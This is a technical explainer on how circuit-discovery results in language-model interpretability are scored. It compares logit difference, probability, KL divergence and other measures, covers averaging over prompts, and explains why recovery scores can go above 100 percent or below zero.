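Probability also can't fall below zero, so it can miss components that suppress the correct answer. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the logit of the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", logit difference and KL divergence detected both heads, but probability missed 11.10.

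In the corrupted run, the original correct name has an average probability of only 0.03. Adding a suppressive head's clean output can at most reduce this to 0, so the effect cannot be below −0.03. The mean effect over all heads was 0.003 and the standard deviation 0.015, so the detection threshold of two standard deviations from the mean was −0.027 for suppressive heads. A head would have to eliminate nearly all of the remaining probability to reach it. Head 11.10 missed the threshold with an effect of −0.022.

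With noise, the right name kept an average probability of 0.13, which left more room for it to fall, and probability detected both suppressive heads. Zhang and Nanda then replaced all the names with three unrelated ones, which cut the probability of the original name to 0.0005. Probability now detected neither head, while logit difference still detected both. A stronger corruption therefore makes probability less able to detect heads that suppress the answer.

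With replaced words, the three measures did equally well on some types of head, each detecting three of the four S-inhibition heads and one of the two induction heads. Zhang and Nanda still advise against using probability in general, because researchers usually do not know in advance whether a circuit contains suppressive components.

### Why a KL score cannot exceed 100 percent

KL divergence is never negative. The proof uses the inequality ln x ≤ x − 1, which holds for every positive x and is an equality only at x = 1. Setting x = Q(i) / P(i) gives

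D = −Σ_i P(i) ln(Q(i) / P(i)) ≥ −Σ_i P(i) (Q(i) / P(i) − 1) = Σ_i P(i) − Σ_i Q(i) = 0

because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. D_patched is therefore at least 0, and R_KL = 1 − D_patched / D_corrupted is at most 1. It equals 1 only if the patched run gives every token the same probability as the clean run.

The KL score has no lower limit. It is negative whenever the patched run is further from the clean run than the corrupted run is. If a patch in the two-answer model lowers the logit difference to −8, D rises to 7.77, about twice its corrupted value, and the KL score is −101 percent. The same run scores −50 percent in logit difference and −2 percent in probability, because the probability was already close to zero in the corrupted run.

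Because of the upper limit, overshooting the clean value lowers a patched run's score under KL divergence but raises it under logit difference. The reduction can be very small. At LD = 8, which is 4 above the clean value, D is 0.054. At LD = 0, which is 4 below, D is 0.603, eleven times as large. D is smaller for the overshoot because it takes probability from a wrong answer that had only 2 percent, while the undershoot takes it from an answer that had 98 percent.

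A KL score of 98.6 percent in this model could therefore come from a logit difference of 8, which has a logit difference score of 150 percent, or from one of about 2.2, which has a score of 78 percent. The KL score alone does not show whether the circuit's logit difference is above or below the clean model's.

### Saturation and thresholds

Log-probability avoids the floor that makes probability insensitive to suppressive heads, since the logarithm of a very small probability can keep falling. However, it saturates at high probabilities. In the two-answer model, its slope with respect to LD is 1 − p_r, which falls from near 1 to near 0 as the right answer becomes more likely. Raising LD from −4 to −2 increases the log-probability by 1.89, while raising it from 2 to 4 increases it by only 0.11.

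Heimersheim and Nanda plot several measures layer by layer for one patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Log-probability stops rising meaningfully after layer 17, although the model's confidence, as measured by logit difference, can still increase. Probability jumps around layer 17, where logit difference rises only modestly, and levels off after layer 18.

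Rank, the position of the right answer in the model's list of likely next tokens, changes sharply around layer 15 and barely changes elsewhere. Accuracy has the same weakness, because it measures only whether the right answer comes first. In the example with four equal heads, restoring one head leaves the wrong answer ahead, restoring two produces a tie, and restoring three puts the right answer first. Someone who restored the heads one by one and tracked accuracy could conclude that only the third head matters.

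For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for exploring a model. They consider accuracy more suitable for confirming a finished circuit, since the important question is often whether the circuit gets the answer right.

Some researchers use the right answer's logit by itself. It does not saturate, but it has no natural zero, because adding 1 to every logit leaves the output probabilities unchanged. A component that raises all logits equally would therefore look helpful. Subtracting the mean of all the logits reduces this problem, and TransformerLens, a widely used library for such experiments, does so by default.

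### What logit difference leaves out

The main argument for logit difference is that it isolates the choice between two answers. Zhang and Nanda describe a head that raises the logits of all names equally, so its contribution cancels in the logit difference. The head helps predict that a name comes next, but it has no role in choosing between John and Mary, so it does not belong in the IOI circuit.

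Suppose the clean probabilities are 49 percent for "Mary", 1.4 percent for "John" and 49.6 percent for all other words combined. A patch that adds 1 to the logits of both names raises the probability of "Mary" to 71 percent, which looks like a large improvement. The KL divergence from the clean run is 0.12, which would suggest damage. The logit difference does not change, and the model is exactly as good as before at choosing between the two names.

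The logit difference is useful only if the wrong answer is chosen sensibly. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual choice as a contrasting completion with the same syntactic form. In IOI both answers are names, so general knowledge of grammar does not raise the logit difference. Corrupting a prompt with random noise does not supply a wrong answer, so Zhang and Nanda used the one from their word-replacement prompts for both kinds of corruption.

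The logit difference can also grow because the wrong answer becomes less likely, even if the right answer becomes no more likely. A patch that only damages the model can raise it this way, as a later section explains. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two answers' logits or log-probabilities separately.

### Tasks with several right answers

Some tasks do not have a single right token. In the Greater-Than task, the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" allows any ending from 42 to 99. Hanna and colleagues measure performance by the probability difference

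Σ p(y) for y from 42 to 99, minus Σ p(y) for y from 00 to 41

They use the same kind of measure for subject-verb agreement, where "The keys on the cabinet" should be followed by "are", "have" or another plural verb, and for naming categories, where "gems" and "gemstones" are both right. The right answers are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to the probability that the model gives any one of them.

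A difference between sums of logits does not have this meaning. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) describes a logit difference for subject-verb agreement that adds up the logits of all singular verbs and subtracts those of all plural verbs. If the two groups differ in size, adding the same amount to every logit changes this difference but not the model's output probabilities. In the 1741 example there are 58 right endings and 42 wrong ones, so adding 1 to every logit would add 16 to the difference.

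Averaging within each group removes this problem. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) studies how models express their certainty in words, with ten classes such as "Highly likely". Its measure is the logit of the class the model chose in the clean run minus the mean logit of the other nine. But the mean gives an implausible class as much weight as a close competitor, so a patch can change the measure a great deal without affecting any likely answer.

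A third option is the log-odds between the groups, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the right answers' total probability to the wrong answers' total probability. With one answer in each group, it equals the logit difference. Like the logit difference, it is unbounded, and it depends heavily on very small probabilities when the model almost never gives a wrong answer.

Wu and colleagues follow the common convention of using logit difference when the right and wrong answers are single tokens, as in IOI, and probability difference otherwise. Probability difference reintroduces the sigmoid. In the two-answer model, it equals 2p_r − 1, so its recovery score is identical to the score for p_r, with the same flattening at both ends. A suppressive component can therefore be hard to find in a Greater-Than circuit if the corrupted run already puts nearly all its probability on the wrong years.

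### The case for the full output

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer KL divergence in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. It replaces each edge's activation with the corrupted one, and permanently removes the edge if this increases the KL divergence from the full model by less than a chosen threshold.

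KL divergence suits this procedure because it applies to any next-token prediction without a list of right and wrong answers, and it has a target of 0. Logit difference has no fixed target when the algorithm maximizes it. In one run of an early version that did so on IOI, the logit difference of the remaining subgraph ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with a reference value of 3.55. Suppressive components cause much of the problem, because deleting them raises the logit difference.

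Conmy and colleagues also tried minimizing the distance between the subgraph's logit difference and the full model's, but this was unstable. When the subgraph's value exceeded the model's, the algorithm discarded components it would otherwise have kept, so the result depended on the order in which it examined them.

Conmy and colleagues compared the measures by checking the edges each algorithm selected against circuits that researchers had found by hand. They scored agreement by the area under the curve of true against false positives, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Besides ACDC, they tested Subnetwork Probing (SP), which learns which components to keep by gradient descent, and Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP), which ranks components using gradients. Each cell below gives the result with KL divergence, then the result with the task's own measure, which is logit difference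 for docstrings and IOI and probability difference for Greater-Than.

| Algorithm | Docstring completion | Greater-Than | IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.982 / 0.972 | 0.853 / 0.461 | 0.869 / 0.589 |
| SP | 0.937 / 0.942 | 0.806 / 0.812 | 0.823 / 0.707 |
| HISP | 0.805 / 0.821 | 0.693 / 0.706 | 0.789 / 0.836 |

KL divergence improved ACDC's results a lot on two of the three tasks, while HISP did slightly better with the task's own measure on all three. The evidence favours KL divergence for ACDC and is mixed for the other two methods. Conmy and colleagues call KL divergence the least flawed measure they tried, but say that the results vary too much between tasks for a general conclusion. They also warn that the circuits found by hand probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

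In principle, KL divergence should help find suppressive components, because removing one changes the output whether or not the change improves the answer. In the IOI experiments, ACDC recovered the suppressive heads with KL divergence only at very small thresholds, and it never recovered them with logit difference. The two-answer model suggests one reason, since overshooting adds little KL divergence there. GPT-2 small is much less certain on IOI than that model, though, so the imbalance between overshooting and undershooting should be milder.

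The main drawback of KL divergence is its breadth, since, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, it tracks a lot of variation that may be irrelevant. For example, a circuit's recovery score based on KL divergence falls if the ablation shifts probability between "the", "him" and other possible continuations, even if the circuit still picks the right name.

KL divergence also causes a problem for edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of patching an edge by multiplying the change in its activation by the gradient of a loss in the clean run. KL divergence is at its minimum in the clean run, so its gradient there is zero and EAP would give every edge a score of zero. Hanna and colleagues use a variant that averages gradients over blends of the clean and corrupted prompts, where the gradients are not zero.

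Wu and colleagues got infinite KL divergences with Pythia-160M at both of the numerical precisions they used. Softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero, but a computer can round a very small one down to zero, and dividing by it makes the KL divergence infinite. Computing the log probabilities directly from the logits avoids the division. Wu and colleagues reached the same qualitative conclusions with KL divergence as with their other measures.

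A circuit can be selected with one measure and scored with another. Hanna and colleagues selected edges using either the task's measure or KL divergence, then scored all the circuits with the task's measure. On the category-naming task, their method with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of at most 2,000 edges, while exact patching did not. They are cautious about this result because the circuit may have scored high by omitting heads that work against the right answer.

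### When the measures disagree

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing many measures for every patched run, since this takes very little extra computation compared with running the model. They suggest a table with a row for each experiment and a column for each measure. Agreement between measures is stronger evidence than any single score. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* similarly calculates a separate recovery percentage for its logit difference, the confidence the model expresses, and the share of trials in which the model's top choice differs from the clean run.

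The probability and logit difference scores can disagree because of the shape of the curves or because the model's behaviour has really changed. The identity for p_r helps to separate these cases: p_r is the two answers' total probability multiplied by the right answer's share of it, and that share depends only on the logit difference. If the total has hardly changed, the disagreement comes from the sigmoid. If it has changed, the patch has affected how likely the model is to give either answer at all.

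| Pattern | Possible explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Probability score above the logit difference score, both under 100% | Flattening of the sigmoid near the clean value | Raw logit differences |
| High logit difference score, low probability score | Other words have gained probability | Total probability of the two answers |
| High logit difference score, low KL score | The circuit makes the right choice but changes other predictions | Tokens that contribute most to D |
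| Logit difference score far above 100%, KL score just below it | Overshoot | Suppressive components outside the circuit |
| Logit difference rises, log-probability of the right answer does not | The wrong answer has become less likely | Each answer's log-probability |
| Accuracy stays at 0%, logit difference score rises | The patch has not reached the threshold | Other components that add to the same answer |

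If the disagreement remains, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. This is reasonable for a claim about one decision, such as which of two names comes next. A high logit difference score is not enough to show that a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on a kind of prompt, and a low KL score is evidence against that claim even if the circuit always chooses the right name. Researchers should therefore decide which claim the circuit is meant to support before looking at the scores, because with this many measures, one will often make the circuit look good.

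## Averaging the score over many prompts

Researchers usually publish one recovery score for a dataset of hundreds or thousands of prompts. They can average the logit differences over the prompts and compute one score from the averages, or compute a score for each prompt and average the scores. The two methods can give very different percentages for the same circuit on the same prompts.

### The two orders of calculation

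For prompt i, let c_i be the clean value, b_i the baseline, y_i the patched value and g_i = c_i − b_i the gap. The ratio of averages is

R_A = Σ (y_i − b_i) / Σ g_i

where the number of prompts N cancels from the top and bottom. The average of per-prompt ratios is

R_P = (1/N) Σ (y_i − b_i) / g_i

Consider three invented IOI prompts and a baseline of zero, as in Wang and colleagues' test:

| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Score on this prompt | Share of the total gap |
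|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 87.5% | 56% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 83.3% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1,000% | 1.4% |

The circuit's values add up to 7.0 and the full model's to 7.1, so R_A is 99 percent. R_P, the average of the three per-prompt scores, is 390 percent.

Both numbers are weighted averages of the scores in the fourth column. R_P gives every prompt the same weight, so it estimates the expected score on a prompt drawn at random. R_A weights each prompt by its share of the total gap, so prompts on which the model is confident count most. It estimates how much of the model's total preference for the right answers the circuit reproduces.

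The difference between them is

R_A − R_P = Cov(R_i, g_i) / mean(g)

where R_i is the score on prompt i and Cov is the covariance, which is negative when high scores tend to go with small gaps. When the average gap is positive, R_P exceeds R_A exactly when this covariance is negative.

### Why one small gap can dominate

If e_i = y_i − c_i is the circuit's error on a prompt, the score on that prompt is 1 + e_i / g_i. The circuit's error on prompt 3 is 0.9, which adds 900 percentage points to the score because the gap g_3 is only 0.1. The same error on prompt 1 would add 22.5 points. Prompt 3 contributes 333 of the 390 points in R_P.

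The sign of a small gap matters as much as its size. GPT-2 small gives the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one on 0.7 percent of IOI prompts, so a large dataset contains some negative logit differences and probably others very close to zero. If the full model's logit difference on prompt 3 were −0.1 instead of 0.1, that prompt's score would be −1,000 percent. R_P would fall from 390 to −276 percent, while R_A would rise from 99 to 101 percent.

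Adding prompts does not necessarily solve this problem. A larger dataset gives each outlier less weight, but it is also likely to contain a smaller gap. If the gaps vary continuously through zero and the circuit's errors do not shrink near zero, these two effects offset each other and R_P does not converge.

Subtracting a corrupted baseline on each prompt can help because the model's general preference for one name cancels out of the gap between the clean and corrupted values. Suppose the model generally prefers "John" to "Mary" by 1.4 in logit difference, and the sentence adds 1.5 in favour of the right name. If the right name is "Mary", the clean value for "Mary" minus "John" is 0.1. Swapping the names' roles gives −2.9, so the gap is 3.0. A circuit value of 1.0 then scores 130 percent, compared with 1,000 percent without the baseline.

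### The spread on the IOI task

Miller and colleagues compared the two orders on the IOI circuit, mean-ablating the nodes outside it as Wang and colleagues had done. Computing a score for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher percentages. The covariance formula implies that the circuit tended to score higher on prompts where the full model's logit difference was small.

A few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit with a logit difference of 2 would score 20,000 percent on a prompt where the full model's logit difference was 0.01, so scores this high do not require an unusually strong circuit output.

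Even without these outliers, the interquartile range (the middle half of the prompts) was up to 50 percentage points wide. On a prompt with the model's average logit difference of 3.56, 50 points is a difference of 1.8 in logits, which multiplies the odds between the two names by about six. Averaging over both name orders also hides the circuit's lower scores on prompts of the form "Mary and John … John". Miller and colleagues found similar variation between prompts when they measured the probability of the right answer in the docstring circuit.

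They conclude that the IOI circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. In their view, a good circuit's score should vary little across prompts, because otherwise researchers have partly selected the circuit for having very high scores that offset very low ones. They recommend reporting both the average and the worst case.

Some published work scores each prompt first and then averages the scores. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how four small language models detect arithmetic errors such as "5 + 8 = 16". For each of eight prompt templates, they ranked each model's edges on 5,000 pairs of prompts and tested circuits on another 1,000. They started with the 100 highest-ranked edges and added 20 at a time until the average of the per-prompt scores was between 99 and 101 percent.

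They kept only pairs on which the model answered both prompts correctly. This should remove most negative gaps, but small positive gaps can remain where the model only narrowly favored the right answer. An average score can meet a target of 99 to 101 percent even when scores on individual prompts lie far above and below it.

### Where the variation comes from

In their 2026 study of variance in circuit discovery, Wu and colleagues offer an explanation for the extreme scores. They measured the absolute difference between each prompt's score and 1, which they called unfaithfulness. Scores of 0.8 and 1.2 both have an unfaithfulness of 0.2.

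Averaging importance scores over prompts might produce a circuit that suits some prompts better than others. To rule this out, the researchers found a separate circuit for each prompt, with the same target number of edges. The scores still varied greatly. In one experiment on subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, with a target of 826 edges, most prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one had a value of about 20. That means its score was about 2,100 or −1,900 percent, even though they had chosen the circuit for that prompt alone.

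On the same prompt, a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, but larger circuits reached about 80, even though a circuit should approach the full model as it gains edges. Wu and colleagues argue that a small circuit can match the model on a single prompt by coincidence while computing something different on others. They therefore also recorded, for each circuit size, the worst unfaithfulness among all circuits of that size or larger.

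They then compared these values with the gap on each prompt. Prompts with small gaps tended to have high unfaithfulness but smaller raw differences between the circuit's output and the model's. The extreme scores therefore come mainly from dividing by a gap near zero.

The raw error does not shrink in proportion to the gap, and division alone does not explain why. Wu and colleagues attribute this to what they call selective contribution scaling, in which the most important edges contribute much more when the gap is larger, while the many minor edges contribute about as much as before. Suppose the edges in a circuit contribute 3.6 on one prompt and the edges outside it contribute 0.4, so the circuit recovers 90 percent of a gap of 4. On another prompt, the same circuit contributes 0.2 and the remaining edges 0.3, so it recovers 40 percent of a gap of 0.5. The circuit's raw error is smaller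 on the second prompt, at 0.3 instead of 0.4, but its score is much lower.

Wu and colleagues checked these correlations in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, on every template of three tasks (subject-verb agreement, IOI and Greater-Than) and at a range of circuit sizes. The trends generally held, but many individual correlations were not statistically significant. They explain that some templates are so easy that nearly all prompts score well, which leaves little variation to explain. On Greater-Than, however, the raw error first rose with the gap and then fell, so they excluded the prompts with the largest gaps from that analysis.

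They call the variation between prompts largely benign. Their evidence supports this for scores in the thousands of percent. It is weaker for the 50-point interquartile range that Miller and colleagues found, because a few extreme prompts cannot make the middle half of the scores that wide. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit found by hand, with a different ablation and no baseline, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. The raw errors on the IOI prompts would show how much of the interquartile range reflects real differences between the circuit and the model.

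### Other kinds of variation

The same study distinguishes two other kinds of variation that arise before scoring and change which circuit researchers find. One occurs when they repeat the search on new prompts of the same kind. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, had found that importance scores differ between prompts even when researchers compute them exactly rather than estimate them with gradients. When researchers average these scores over a finite dataset and keep only the top edges, small fluctuations produce different circuits. Méloux and colleagues could run the exact calculation only for GPT-2 small on IOI and Greater-Than.

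Wu and colleagues attribute part of this instability to the way existing methods estimate an edge's importance. Hanna and colleagues' gradient method gives equal weight to each step between the corrupted and the clean prompt. Wu and colleagues weight each gradient by how much the edge's activation changes during that step. They drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, found a circuit on each set, and measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges in either. Across four models, their method's overlaps were at least as high as the older method's, and often higher, but it did not consistently produce more faithful circuits.

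The other kind of variation comes from wording. Wu and colleagues found that different sentence templates for the same task activate different circuits. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompts fell into two groups by template, and the circuits of the two groups barely overlapped. In one case, they ran a prompt with the circuit found for a prompt from another template. That circuit favoured the wrong verb form by 0.224 in probability difference, while the full model favoured the right form by 0.120 and the prompt's own circuit favoured it by 0.072.

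A dataset that mixes templates can therefore mix mechanisms, and a single average does not show this. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) created an extreme case by combining two unrelated tasks in equal parts, sums such as "10 + 50 =" and questions about which object was in a given box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit found on the sums alone scored 92 percent on the sums and −17 percent on the box questions. A circuit found on the mixture scored 92 percent on the sums and 70 percent on the box questions, while a circuit found on the box questions alone scored 60 percent on them.

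Only 28 percent of the mixed circuit's edges appeared in both single-task circuits, and another 70 percent appeared in just one of them. The mixed circuit was largely two circuits combined, but its scores did not show this, and a separate score for each task would not have shown it either. Rai and colleagues detected the mixture by testing each single-task circuit on the other task and comparing the edges.

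Variants of a single task can also behave this way. Across three models, Rai and colleagues tested 136 pairs of variants that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter. Each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 of the pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 93 percent on those questions and 27 percent on questions about the eighth.

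### Choosing an order and reporting the spread

Wu and colleagues prefer the ratio of averages for two reasons. Most search methods add up importance scores over all prompts, so they look for a circuit that explains the model's total behaviour, which R_A also measures. R_A is also less affected by prompts with small gaps, where a large percentage error may be a small error in the output. Wu and colleagues concede that a search method could divide each prompt's contribution by its gap, which would suit R_P better. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports the same instability in scores for single questions, and a later section covers the alternative it proposes.

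The first reason, matching the score to the search method, matters less to someone who wants to know whether the circuit works on each prompt. They would find the median of the per-prompt scores more useful than the mean. In the three-prompt example, the median is 87.5 percent, which describes prompts 1 and 2 well.

R_A also has a weakness of its own, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The circuit in the example falls short by 0.5 on two prompts and overshoots by 0.9 on the third, so the errors sum to only −0.1 and the score is 99 percent. Without prompt 3 it would be 86 percent. Averaging the sizes of the errors before dividing by the average gap prevents this cancellation:

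E = Σ |y_i − c_i| / Σ g_i

Here E is 1.9 / 7.1, or 27 percent. It uses the same denominator as R_A, so one prompt with a tiny gap cannot dominate it.

| What to report with R_A | Value in the example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Average numerator and average gap | 2.33 and 2.37 | Whether the denominator is large enough for a stable score |
| Median of the per-prompt scores | 87.5% | The score on a typical prompt |
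| Average size of the error over the average gap (E) | 27% | Errors that cancel in R_A |
| Largest raw error, with the clean value | +0.9, where the model's value is 0.1 | The worst prompts |
| R_A for each template or name order | Not applicable | Groups of prompts on which the circuit fails |

The worst prompts should be those with the largest raw errors, because ranking by percentage mostly selects prompts with small gaps. None of these figures measures whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as the model, which a later section covers.

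The score also needs an interval that shows how much it depends on the particular prompts in the test set, and bootstrapping provides one. The researcher draws N prompts at random from the N in the test set, allowing repeats, computes the score on this new set, and does this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the scores form the interval. Each draw should keep a prompt's clean, baseline and patched values together, and the researcher should recompute both the numerator and the gap every time. Holding the gap fixed would leave out the uncertainty in the denominator, which matters most when the gap is small. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), a study of how often AI search engines cite particular websites, uses the same procedure for its own ratio.

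Rai and colleagues bootstrapped their test sets of 200 prompts to estimate how much a circuit's score varies by chance. They counted a circuit as failing on another variant only if its score dropped by more than this.

Bootstrapping prompts measures only the uncertainty from the choice of test prompts. If the researcher found the circuit on the same prompts, the whole interval may be too high, so the test needs prompts that the search did not use. If all the prompts come from a few templates, the interval gives little information about how the score would change with new wording. Resampling whole templates instead of single prompts gives a more realistic interval for a claim about the task in general, but it will often be wide with only 15 templates, as in the IOI dataset.

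## What scores above 100 percent and below zero mean

A recovery score R = (y − b) / (c − b) can fall below zero or above 100 percent because the patched value y can lie beyond the clean value c or the baseline b. The gap c − b can also be negative. A score of 130 percent can therefore come from a circuit that favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does, or from one that does worse than the corrupted run.

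### Sorting the cases by sign

The score exceeds 100 percent when y lies past c, on the side away from b, and falls below zero when y lies past b, on the side away from c. The sign of the gap determines which side is better. The table assumes a measure where higher is better, such as logit difference.

| Gap c − b | Patched value y | Score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above c | Over 100% | Overshoot: the patched run beats the clean run |
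| Positive | Between b and c | 0 to 100% | Partial recovery |
| Positive | Below b | Below 0% | Worse than the baseline |
| Negative | Below c | Over 100% | Worse than both the clean run and the baseline |
| Negative | Between c and b | 0 to 100% | Looks like ordinary recovery, but a higher score means a lower output measure |
| Negative | Above b | Below 0% | Better than both the clean run and the baseline |
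| Near zero | Anywhere | Any value | Small changes in c or b can change the size and sign of the score |

For cross-entropy loss, where lower is better, the gap is normally negative, and "better" and "worse" change places throughout the table.

The choice of corrupted prompt affects how often the gap is negative. If the corruption changes the right answer and the model answers both prompts correctly, the logit difference is positive in the clean run and negative in the corrupted run, so the gap must be positive. If the corruption removes information without changing the right answer, the model can do better on the corrupted prompt, which makes the gap negative.

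The baseline also affects what a negative score means. Miller and colleagues subtract no baseline, so a negative score in their IOI experiments means that the circuit gives the wrong name the higher logit. With a name-swapped baseline of −3.5, the score is negative only if the circuit favours the wrong name by more than 3.5.

### How omitting a suppressive component causes overshoot

Suppose the logit difference in the John and Mary example is the sum of contributions from three components. Component A contributes +3.5, B contributes +1.5, and S, a suppressive component, contributes −1.5. The baseline is 0, so the full model's logit difference is 3.5.

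| Components kept | Logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | 100% |
| A and B | 5.0 | 143% |
| A and S | 2.0 | 57% |
| B and S | 0 | 0% |
| S | −1.5 | −43% |
| A, B and S (the full model) | 3.5 | 100% |

If a_k is the contribution of component k, the unrecovered fraction of the gap is

1 − R = (sum of a_k over the omitted components) / (c − b)

If the gap is positive, the score exceeds 100 percent exactly when the contributions of the omitted components sum to a negative number. The circuit of A and B scores 143 percent because it omits S, so its score is evidence that something outside the circuit works against the right answer. A researcher can look for it by adding the omitted components back one at a time and checking which ones lower the logit difference.

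The score is exactly 100 percent when the omitted contributions add up to zero, even if they are not zero individually. Component A scores 100 percent by itself because B and S cancel. A researcher who stopped there would miss two components, each with an effect 43 percent as large as the full model's logit difference.

Ablating the whole circuit also fails to detect the omitted components. Ablating A leaves B and S, which give a logit difference of 0, so the mirror score N is also 100 percent. Ablating B or S individually in the full model does detect them, since ablating B lowers the logit difference to 2.0 and ablating S raises it to 5.0.

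Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as an unsolved problem. A circuit that contains half of the positive components and none of the negative ones can appear to recover all of the model's performance, or more. For example, if the positive components contribute 7 to the logit difference and the negative ones contribute −3.5, the full model's logit difference is 3.5, which is also the total from half of the positive contributions alone.

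Overshoot can occur even when no component outside the circuit opposes the answer. Ablating most of the model can change s, the scale that layer normalization divides by. If s shrinks by a fifth, every remaining direct contribution to the logit difference grows by a quarter. Interactions between components can have similar effects. An overshoot of a few percent is therefore weak evidence for a suppressive component. Larger overshoots, such as the scores of 1.167 and 1.486 that a later section reports for automatically found IOI circuits, need an explanation.

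### Three multiple-choice questions

*Query Circuits* looks for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single question and gives three examples of scores outside the usual range. The questions come from the marketing section of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and the model is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 edges. The output measure is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones. Each corrupted prompt keeps the four options but replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?"

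| | Edges in circuit | Clean value c | Corrupted value b | Circuit's value y | Published score | Score from the rounded values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 5,000 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Query 2 | 250,000 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 1.36 |
| Query 3 | 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | −1.53 |

The last two columns differ because the published inputs are rounded to two decimal places. Rounding can change each input by up to 0.005, which would hardly matter if the gap were large. The gap for Query 1 is only 0.12, so inputs that round to the published values could give any score from 2.0 to about 2.4.

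In Query 1, the circuit overshoots the full model, and the gap between the model and the baseline is small. The full model gives the correct option slightly less probability than the average wrong option, while the circuit gives it slightly more. The circuit's value is only 0.14 above the model's, but that is more than the whole gap, so the score is over 200 percent.

In Query 2, the model does better without the question than with it, so the gap is −0.22. The circuit does worse than both runs, with a value of 0.09. The numerator is −0.30, and dividing it by the negative gap gives a score of 1.32. Someone who saw only this score would probably conclude that the circuit, which contains 65 percent of the model's edges, outperforms the model. The fourth row of the first table describes this case.

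In Query 3, the circuit does worse than the baseline. The full model strongly favours the correct option, and still favours it by 0.53 when the question is missing, which is the baseline. *Query Circuits* suggests that position bias, a preference for options in certain places regardless of their content, may explain such results. The circuit favours the wrong options by 0.13, which is 0.66 below the baseline. The negative score is justified here, but its size depends heavily on the baseline. With b = 0 it would be −14 percent.

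Setting b to zero would also give Query 2 a more sensible score of 53 percent, but it would change Query 1's score from 215 percent to −250 percent because its clean value is slightly negative. No baseline makes the ratio reliable when the model has almost no preference to recover.

### Clipping and Normalized Deviation Faithfulness

The simplest remedy is clipping, which replaces every score above 1 with 1 and every score below 0 with 0:

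R_clip = min(max(R, 0), 1)

Clipping keeps extreme values out of averages, but it also changes every score above 100 percent to exactly 100 percent. Query 2's circuit would get 100 percent even though it does worse than both reference runs.

*Query Circuits* proposes Normalized Deviation Faithfulness (NDF), which measures how far the circuit is from the model in either direction:

NDF = 1 − min(|c − y| / |c − b|, 1) = 1 − min(|1 − R|, 1)

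NDF is 1 when the circuit matches the model exactly and 0 when the error is at least as large as the gap. An overshoot lowers it as much as an equally large shortfall. The table applies both remedies to the three queries and to three circuits from the additive example. The last column gives the raw error |c − y|, in logits for the first three rows and in probability for the others.

| Circuit | Score R | Clipped score | NDF | Raw error |
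|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| A and B | 143% | 100% | 0.57 | 1.5 |
| A and S | 57% | 57% | 0.57 | 1.5 |
| Query 1 | 215% | 100% | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Query 2 | 132% | 100% | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Query 3 | −157% | 0% | 0.00 | 1.09 |

NDF handles Query 2 better than clipping does. The circuit's value is fairly close to the model's, and the formula takes the absolute value of the gap, so its sign doesn't matter. However, a reader can't tell from the score of 0.68 that the circuit did worse than both runs, or that the model did better without the question.

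NDF also discards the direction of the error, so the circuit that omits S gets the same value as the one that omits B, although the first contains only positive components and the second contains the suppressor. The two zeros in the table also hide a difference in the size of the error. Query 1's circuit was off by 0.14 and Query 3's by 1.09, but NDF is zero whenever the error exceeds the gap. Because NDF still divides by the gap, a small gap can make a small error look like a complete failure.

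Neither remedy detects the cancelling case, because A alone matches the full model's logit difference, leaving no deviation to penalize. A KL score, which cannot exceed 100 percent, also misses it if the model has only two possible answers, because equal logit differences then mean equal probabilities. With a larger vocabulary, KL divergence could detect the omission of B and S if they also change the probabilities of other words.

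NDF is more practical for averaging scores over individual questions. When the researchers averaged the ordinary score over 152 astronomy questions from MMLU, the extreme per-prompt values described earlier made the average fluctuate widely as circuit size varied. The ordinary score caused less trouble on IOI prompts, where the averages mostly stayed between 0 and 1.

The baseline for an average NDF is above 0, unlike that for an average recovery score. Randomly chosen circuits averaged about 0.1 to 0.2 on multiple-choice questions. Some land within one gap of the clean value by chance, and because NDF has no negative values, the circuits that miss by more cannot offset them.

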